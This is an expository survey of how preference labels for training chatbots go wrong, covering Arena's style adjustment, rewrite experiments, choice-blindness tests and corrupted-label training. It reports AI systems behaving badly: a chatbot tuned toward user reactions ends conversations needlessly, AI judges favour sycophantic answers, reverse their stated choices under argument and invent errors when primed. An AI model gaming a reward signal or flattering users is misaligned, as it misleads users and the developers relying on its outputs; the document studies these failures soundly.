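*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) isolates the effect of user feedback better because it varies the weight of a single signal. The researchers built a reward model that predicts whether users will leave a "Love" reaction on a message. They trained two versions of a chatbot, one with a moderate weight on this prediction and one with a heavy weight, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to an unchanged baseline. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavy one. The version with the heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

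That side effect makes sense if people tend to react when they say goodbye. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots that Meta built for engaging conversation, found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Users also tended to rate the final, concrete answer but not the clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored wordy answers above useful questions. Both patterns are cases of selective reporting.

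The Meta team found two further problems in how its models learned from the ratings. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the task. Recognising the task does not help it choose between two responses to the same request. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest response could not have caused.

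These faults were hard to see in ordinary comparisons. In a small study, scores from the model that predicted thumbs-ups correlated highly with those from the team's usual preference reward model, and the two models gave similar win rates between chatbots. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using the thumbs-up model as a direct training reward and kept it as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. This limits exposure to its errors, though the ranking can still favour responses that say goodbye.

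### How Arena adjusts votes for style

On Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users see both answers when they vote, so votes are less prone to selective reporting than thumbs-up ratings, although users can still leave without voting. The site's operators worried more about misclassification, because users might be voting for long, neatly formatted answers regardless of content.

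LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the correction. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking scores whole models instead of single responses. The adjusted version takes the difference between two models' scores, or strengths, and adds a term for each style feature:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each z starts as a relative difference,

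(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value),

which the method then rescales. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses the strengths alone.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other features. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length was therefore associated with 28% higher odds of winning. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Adjusting for all four features dropped GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

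Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to classify each response's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more terms, which the site added in May 2026 when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The adjusted ranking is the default for text, according to LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results. For search, Arena switched the default back to the unadjusted ranking in August 2025, after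 noticing that style affects votes differently there.

### When style is part of the quality

Arena removes the whole style effect from the ranking, effectively treating all of it as error. That is safe for the left-hand position, which has nothing to do with how good a response is, but less clearly safe for the same-company term. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, found that Google's Gemini models did better in follow-up rounds when the earlier turns also came from a Gemini model. Voters may have liked the consistent style, or the models may have been better at continuing their own family's text.

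Length is even harder to correct for, because a response that shows its reasoning is longer and may also be more accurate. LMSYS named this as a confounder that the regression can't remove. Each γ is the sum of a bias and any real value associated with the feature, and the votes alone can't separate the two.

Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds, and its responses are typically two standard deviations longer. At 0.249 per standard deviation, the length term accounts for about 0.5, so the adjusted ranking shows a tie. If half of the length effect came from useful explanation, A's lead should be 0.25, which is a 56% win rate. The adjustment would then have removed 0.25 of real advantage along with 0.25 of length bias.

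The meaning of a feature such as tone can change with the prompt. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena thinks may reflect users who asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. A harsh reply is the right answer for those users, but a single coefficient for each tone can't distinguish them from users who wanted ordinary help.

One test of the adjustment is whether it brings the ranking closer to independent measures of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this test to 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48. But comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the raw one. *RSI Arena*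 (2026) found a similar result with only ten models. Style control cut the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 365 points to 208, but the correlation with benchmark progress barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

Benchmarks are an imperfect reference for this purpose because they mostly test whether an answer is correct, while users also care whether they can follow it. In the French data, the strongest stable association was with varied vocabulary, which many editors would call good writing. A rise of one standard deviation went with 17% higher odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the results.

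That option isn't available for a reward model, because training needs one score for each response. If a developer subtracts the full style effect and part of that effect reflected real quality, the language model learns to leave out explanations that users needed.

### A quality check that found no faults

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check whose results did not vary with the responses, whereas Arena's votes do, though they may be biased. The paper uses simulated customers of a coffee brand in Singapore to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. An AI judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. A separate pass-or-fail gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure.

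Human reviewers who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the automatic system had caught two (22%). Its detection rate pooled over several batches was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the system reported no failures, but reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot recover those defects from the gate's output. With a recorded share of zero, it becomes

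true share = (specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula scales up the number of failures that a check flags. Here the check flags none, so if specificity is 100%, the estimate is 0% for any sensitivity above zero. If specificity is 99% and sensitivity is 20%, the estimate is −5%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate reports no failures, the true failure rate can't be bounded without human data. This is right when the gate's sensitivity is unknown. If the gate really caught 20% of faulty conversations and raised no false alarms, zero reports in 100 conversations would put the share of faulty ones below about 15%, with 95% confidence. But that bound would be false if the 20% had been measured elsewhere. If the 23 defects had been in 23 separate conversations, a gate with 20% sensitivity would have missed all of them less than 1% of the time.

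The gate's sensitivity to these defects was close to zero by design, because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the judge's scores. The conversations in the smaller batch were also among the 100 that the gate passed, so the two problems caught in that batch probably came from the judge's own log, though Zhang and colleagues credit the gate. With a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, the formula gives 0/0, and every true share from 0% to 100% fits the data.

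A gate that reports some failures allows only a rough correction. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate fails 10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of about 20%, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the gate's specificity, which nobody has measured. Their 20% is also the share of recurring problems the gate catches, while the formula requires the share of faulty conversations it catches.

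The judge's notes described many more problems than the gate reported. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no closer scoring category. A developer could use the notes as the recorded label, have people check a random sample of conversations with and without notes to estimate error rates, and then apply the formula. The useful information was in the text rather than the stored score, as it was with the critiques that exposed the UltraFeedback bug.

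The notes might still miss errors that show up only when someone compares several turns. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway, so the agent had to check the allergy against the drinks already in the cart. People miss such errors too. Two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

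## Experiments on how judgments are made

Vote counts and preference datasets can show that longer or more agreeable answers tend to win, but not why, because those answers usually differ from the losing ones in other ways too. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the cause by changing one feature of a response, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the judgments change. They can also keep the responses the same and change the conditions under which people judge them, such as the wording of the question, the information on the screen or how long they have been working.

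Changing a response shows what raters react to, but not whether they should react to it. Changing raters' working conditions gives more direct evidence of error. Suppose researchers randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of responses either fresh or tired, and the tired group chooses the longer response more often. Because both groups judged the same pairs, response quality can't explain the difference, and at least one group must have made mistakes. The comparison doesn't show which group did, and it can't detect mistakes that both groups make.

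### Rewriting one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how five features of a response affect the choices of reward models, AI judges and people. The features were length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (here, validating the user's view) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The study used 100 questions for each feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions mostly asked about research on language processing.

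GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer. Rewriting can also tidy the grammar or shift the tone, and comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature. Both rewrites have such side effects, so they should largely cancel.

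The method isolates some features better than others. The vague version touches on more aspects of the topic while the specific version covers one in depth, so the two differ in breadth as well as precision. The published instruction for removing list formatting duplicates the one for removing agreeable language, so it is unclear how the researchers made the plain versions for the structure test.

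Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the reference label. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because the questions required specialist knowledge.

All four reward models in the study were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Their scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, averaged over the five features. The rate was about 15% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. People chose the longer version in 34% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60%. People chose the version with more jargon in 21% of pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 48%. Three commercial AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

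Some of these conflicts probably come from mistakes in the majority votes. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that the three raters were unanimous on 57% of the vagueness pairs, 32% of the jargon pairs, 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The votes on individual length and sycophancy pairs were therefore no more consistent than random choices.

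Even a perfect reward model would often conflict with a majority like that. Suppose each of three raters independently picks the better response 65% of the time. They would be unanimous on 32% of pairs, as the raters were for jargon, and their majority would be wrong on 28%. A reward model that was right about every pair would therefore conflict with the majority on 28% of them.

### Tracing the preferences to training data

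To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from Skywork. When only one response in a pair had list-like structure, that response had been chosen 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers suggest that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

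This explanation fits some features better than others. Structure had a large imbalance in the training data, but the reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did. Length and vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new human judgments. People mostly chose the shorter version, so the training labels probably did little to make the reward models favour length. Testing the explanation properly would require training the same reward model with and without the imbalance.

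### Adding counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with extra training. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, without changing the label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

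The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the conflict rate.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with the feature | Change in conflicts with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

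Conflicts with the majority clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version much less often but disagreed with the majority almost as much as before. The training may have lowered the scores of long answers in general without teaching the models which ones people liked. Noise in the majority votes on length could also have hidden a real improvement.

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also lowered the share of longer versions chosen from 60% to 45% and the share of versions with jargon chosen from 48% to about 23%, but it reduced the RewardBench score by 0.9%.

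Nobody judged the new training pairs. Their labels are correct only if adding the feature never makes the rejected response better than the chosen one. That is a reasonable assumption for needless jargon, but people chose the structured version in about nine out of ten test pairs. Adding a list could therefore make some rejected responses better than the chosen ones, and their labels would then be wrong.

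### When the majority shares the bias

The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the models' starting point as conservative and the further reduction as overcorrection. But if most people choose flattery too often, a reward model that matches them is biased too, and comparing it with the human majority can't reveal that bias.

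In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher than that of a non-sycophantic model's, in both hypothetical and live conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several chatbot personas in everyday tasks. Participants gave the objective persona an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified chatbot.

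The effect also depends on the amount of flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used five versions of each response, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants rated neutral or affirming responses higher than critical ones, but ratings fell as the validation became excessive. A single error rate for "the more agreeable response" would average over pairs where mild validation wins too often and pairs where heavy flattery puts people off. The reference label for sycophancy needs to come from something other than popularity, such as a check of whether the user's claim is true.

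### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowdworkers' factual error labels with the researchers' own, more careful labels on a smaller set of responses. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers were allowed to look things up when marking errors. The table excludes refusals.

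| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive responses, although these contained the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

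Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious responses shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers accounts for this, but the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. A separate group also gave more assertive responses higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assured.

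Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone more cleanly. They wrote explanations of moral verdicts about a picture and a short text, planted errors in many of them, and changed the tone by swapping words such as "might" and "clearly". Each of the 800 people in the study judged a single explanation. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone made almost no difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

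Those percentages average 46%, well below the 58% for flawed explanations alone, so they appear to include explanations without a planted error. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on omissions, which were also the hardest errors to notice. Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 16% of those without a planted error.

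### Changing what raters see or are asked

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people judged routes in a driving game while keeping its scoring rules fixed. The game gave points for coins and for reaching a goal. Participants compared short routes, which they could judge by the points collected so far or by the quality of the decisions. The researchers displayed a measure of one of these criteria, trained people to use it, or changed only the question. Each method shifted preferences towards at least one of the intended criteria, although training did not always carry over to a new game.

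These tasks are very different from comparing chatbot answers, but Hosking and colleagues found a related effect with text. When people had just checked a response for specific errors, their overall scores tracked those errors more closely than other people's scores did. A checklist can therefore change which faults count in the final label, which may make the label better or worse.

Showing raters someone else's opinion is riskier. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated a chatbot's reply, saw the problems GPT-4 had found in it, and could then revise their rating. The revised ratings moved towards GPT-4's, and annotators agreed with one another more. Agreement would rise whether they had noticed real faults or copied GPT-4's mistakes.

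AI judges respond to such cues too. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to find language errors and sometimes told them a false number to expect. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one error without a cue and exactly six when told there were six. The added errors were trivial or invented. Wording can also improve detection. When Park and colleagues asked models to look for planted errors, the models caught 31% of omissions with a generic question and 79% with a list of error types. They raised false alarms on 20% of clean explanations in both cases. Error rates measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

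### Choices swapped without the rater's knowledge

In psychology, choice blindness is a failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the rejected option. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in preference labelling. Fifty participants each picked the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them only the response they had rejected on the next page, told them it was their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better.

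Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. AI raters sorted the written explanations by which response each explanation described.

| Explanation | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Matched the response the participant had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response | 21% |
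| Too general to match either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

A 91% rate of undetected swaps doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, or even unstable. Participants had already made their choice, and the swap changed only what the next page displayed. If everyone had picked the better response and then forgotten which one it was, every label would be correct and most swaps would still go unnoticed. Some participants may also have noticed a swap but assumed it was a glitch, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore not a realistic error rate for training experiments such as Wu's own runs with deliberately flipped labels. Repeated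 choices on the same pair, which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for, would test stability more directly.

The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on raters to notice when the software has stored a label in reverse. It also weakens the case for using written explanations to confirm a label, because a fifth of the explanations fitted a response the participant had rejected.

Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, a result that is closer to a measure of label error. The earlier formula for repeat ratings gives an error rate of about 33%, although differences in taste would lower the true figure and shared mistakes would raise it.

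### AI judges told that they chose the other response

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model compared two responses and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials.

The models' first answer and both responses were still in the conversation, so they could look up what they had chosen. The result therefore doesn't mean that their preferences were more stable than people's. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every mistake, perhaps by comparing the responses again.

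In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. This comes closer to producing wrong labels than the human experiment does, because the judge's stated preference changes while the responses stay the same. Such reversals would affect a dataset only if somebody argued with the judge before storing its answer, but a prompt that reveals which response the developer hopes will win could have a similar effect.

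### A proposal to audit raters' state

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged exposure to distressing material strains raters and leads them to favour responses that validate the user immediately, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They present no data on raters, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling.

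Their calculation shows why a small shift could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and, in those, raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The validating response's share of all choices then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. If the split was even before, this gives the validating response a lead of 0.12 in score. With a drift penalty β of 0.25, training would multiply the odds of a validating answer by about 1.6.

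The judgments of raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material might also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift much harder to estimate, but no larger.

They make five predictions:

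1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral ones.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice.
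5. On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support than refuse.

Only the first prediction concerns raters, while the others concern finished models, which may sound warm because their developers wanted them to. The planned pilot study compares three training stages of the open model Tülu 3 on 200 prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it can check their measures of style but not whether strain caused the style.

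Testing the first prediction would require logs of who made each label, how long that rater had been working and what they had seen before, including any safety work for the same employer. Available datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but rarely record what raters had seen before. The proposed substitute for that history is the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent tasks.

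Two studies show what can be learned from simpler logs. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row in the late batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed people as they compared 60 pairs of stories and found no sign of rushing. However, people's preferences can shift even when their pace is steady, and a run of identical labels may be correct if similar items arrive together.

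To separate the effect of the rater's state from that of the material, researchers could randomly assign raters to label either distressing or neutral prompts first, then have everyone judge the same pairs. Detecting a shift from 50% to 65% with 80% probability would take about 170 independent judgments per group, and more if each rater contributed several. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies of induced stress, but note that these would need ethical review because they could harm participants.

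### Blinding and interviewer checks

Clinical trials often blind the person who assesses a patient's outcome, so that knowing the treatment can't influence the record. Preference platforms can likewise hide which model wrote each response and randomise the order of the responses, but they can't hide length or tone from somebody judging the whole response. For factual accuracy, a developer could get closer to blinding by giving a checker a list of the claims without their confident wording. Experts who provide reference labels should also work without seeing the recorded label, since they might drift towards it as the annotators in *Soda-Eval* drifted towards GPT-4.

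Interviewers in health surveys sometimes influence the answers. Researchers can record who conducted each interview and compare results between interviewers. If they assign respondents to interviewers at random, large differences are unlikely to come from the respondents. A developer could do the same by assigning pairs at random to raters, employers and times of day, if the logs record all three.

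Such comparisons would still miss a bias that every rater has throughout the day. To find it, the developer could place pairs with reference labels at random points in each session. Those pairs would show how often raters are wrong, and whether they make more mistakes late in a shift or after viewing distressing material.

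## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by reversing some labels in an existing preference dataset and training a model on the result. They know which labels they reversed, so they can also check whether a correction undoes the damage.

### The damage from random flips

Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels, measuring accuracy (how often the chosen response scored higher) and the reward margin (how much higher it scored on average).

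The margin fell much faster than accuracy as more labels were reversed. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that reversing 16.3% of the labels halves the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halves the larger one's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, where the labels are random and the model did no better than chance.

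Randomly flipping labels shrinks the score gap between two responses, as in the earlier example of evenly spread mistakes, but at flip rates below 50% it doesn't change which one scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it hardly changes.

Errors that lean one way can do more harm than random errors, even when fewer labels are wrong. If the shorter response should win 55% of comparisons, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers its win rate to 53%. If raters instead mislabel a fifth of its wins and make no mistakes in the other direction, its win rate falls to 44%. The reward model then ranks the longer response higher, although only 11% of the labels are wrong.

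Wu could measure the damage by testing on labels without the added errors. Test labels from the same biased raters would not reveal it.

Random flips also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. Even with 50% flips, when the labels carry no information, longer responses tended to rank higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), although the scores barely differed.

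### Flips among close pairs

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the learned preference in both models, while reversing those with the largest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin reversals and 23% after the large-margin ones. Wu argues that real errors may be worse than random ones, because the AI judges in the choice-blindness experiment were easiest to sway when their first preference was weak.

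This result is hard to explain. Suppose a single feature decides every comparison, and the differences in that feature follow a bell curve. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest differences would then teach the model the opposite preference. Reversing them on the 30% with the smallest differences would remove only about a seventh of the initial training signal. Under these assumptions, close pairs should matter least, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

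To see whether corrupted reward models lead to worse responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring one for each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. Choosing with an uncorrupted model raised the grade by 0.335 over a random response. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50% corruption.

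The scores that the corrupted models gave their chosen responses kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, because adding responses to a set can't lower its highest score. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that answers are improving.

The grader's training labels also contained errors. Researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's raters on about 63% of pairs, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. The earlier formula for repeat ratings gives about 25%, if researchers and raters make mistakes equally often.

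### Errors that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random label flips with flips that follow a rule in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used simulated robots instead of language models, so a program could calculate which of two movements was really better. Their rules reversed labels when, for example, the movements were alike, when they differed greatly in joint torque, or when the reward model's prediction was least certain. They then trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters out labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions.

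When 10% of the labels were flipped, the robots did worse with rule-based errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered three tasks and eight kinds of error. When 20% were flipped, they did worse in only 11 of 24. The effect also depended on the task. With 30% of the labels flipped in a running task, the average return was 473 for random flips and 182 for flips where the reward model's predictions were least certain. In a walking task, the average was 363 for random flips and 498 for the least certain predictions.

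RIME's filter often failed to help. In the running task, at least one of three methods without a filter beat RIME in 94% of settings. The filter, like the Cleanlab software described earlier, relies on a model's own predictions, so it can miss errors that the model has learned.

In one test, errors on near-identical pairs did little harm. A small vision-language model labeled image pairs for a pole-balancing task, and 45.8% of its labels were wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. Training still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that flips among close pairs do the most damage.

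### One flip rate for every pair

The simplest corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss for this case. Let d be the chosen response's lead in score, and let a be the flip rate divided by one minus the flip rate. The loss on a pair is

−log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)].

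Apart from a constant, this is the likelihood method described earlier, with one flip rate for all pairs. When a is zero, it is the ordinary loss. A flip rate of 20% makes a equal to 0.25, and the loss on one pair then can't exceed 1.39, however low a probability the model assigns to the label. Labels with very low probability under the model therefore stop affecting training.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on human judgments of summaries, after reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the language model's default answer. The table shows how often the pick won on the summary task when the reward model was based on Llama-3.2-3B.

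| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Robust loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 77.3% | 77.7% | 68.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |

The gain was smaller on HH-RLHF. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 72.6% for the new loss, 72.4% for the robust loss and 69.7% for the ordinary loss.

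Wang and colleagues treat *a* as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, assuming that the better response would win every correctly labelled comparison. That assumption is false where tastes differ, and too high a setting can then erase a minority's preference, as in the earlier example of a 70–30 split.

### Different rates in the two directions

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow two flip rates, one for pairs where the first response is better and one for pairs where the second is. They avoid having to know either rate by using a symmetric loss, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add up to a constant K. An example is σ(−d), since σ(−d) + σ(d) = 1. With a single flip rate ε, the expected loss on a pair is

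(1 − ε) × ℓ(d) + ε × (K − ℓ(d)) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(d) + εK.

Flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but if ε is below one half, the same scores minimise it.

Nishimori and colleagues reduce two flip rates to one by randomly swapping the responses in each pair, since their order is arbitrary. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and raters label all of these correctly but mislabel half of the rest. After random swapping, the flip rate is 10% in both directions.

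This works for raters who favour the response on the left, but not for a length bias, because swapping two responses doesn't change which one is longer. In the earlier advice example, raters mislabel 5% of the pairs where the longer response is better and 35% of those where the shorter one is. With a symmetric loss, pairs in the first group keep 90% of their proper weight (1 − 2 × 0.05) and pairs in the second keep 30%. The reference labels favour each length equally often, but a reward model that can't get every pair right will favour the longer response.

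Nishimori and colleagues motivate their method with a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. If the rater always does so, every label is wrong when the older model's answer is better, but their proof requires both flip rates to be below 50%.

The paper tests the method on image data and on language models, and reports that it improved the language models despite noisy labels. Its theory guarantees only that training improves on the starting model if the scores rank responses correctly. The gaps between scores can still be wrong, and those gaps determine how far training shifts the odds between responses.

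### Predicting which labels are wrong

Xu and colleagues' flip model uses features such as response length to estimate the probability that each label is wrong. To test it, they corrupted labels with a model of the same type, a logistic model with random starting weights. They adjusted the weights until the desired share of labels had a predicted flip probability above 0.8, and reversed those labels. They then trained with a flip model that could use only length.

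With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback reversed, a method that estimates the probability that a label was flipped ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO ranked 51.9% correctly, and the best of the other methods 54.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method ranked 78.9% correctly and DPO 65.0%. The estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones.

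The benefit was less clear without added flips. Accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the trained model's answers were no better than DPO's. They beat the starting model's answers in 66.9% of comparisons, versus 67.0% for DPO. The method also depended on training the flip model first. In one test with 20% flips, skipping that step cut accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use no features of the pair. They give each label a reliability w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the language model assigns to the recorded preference, they model the chance of seeing that label as

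w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

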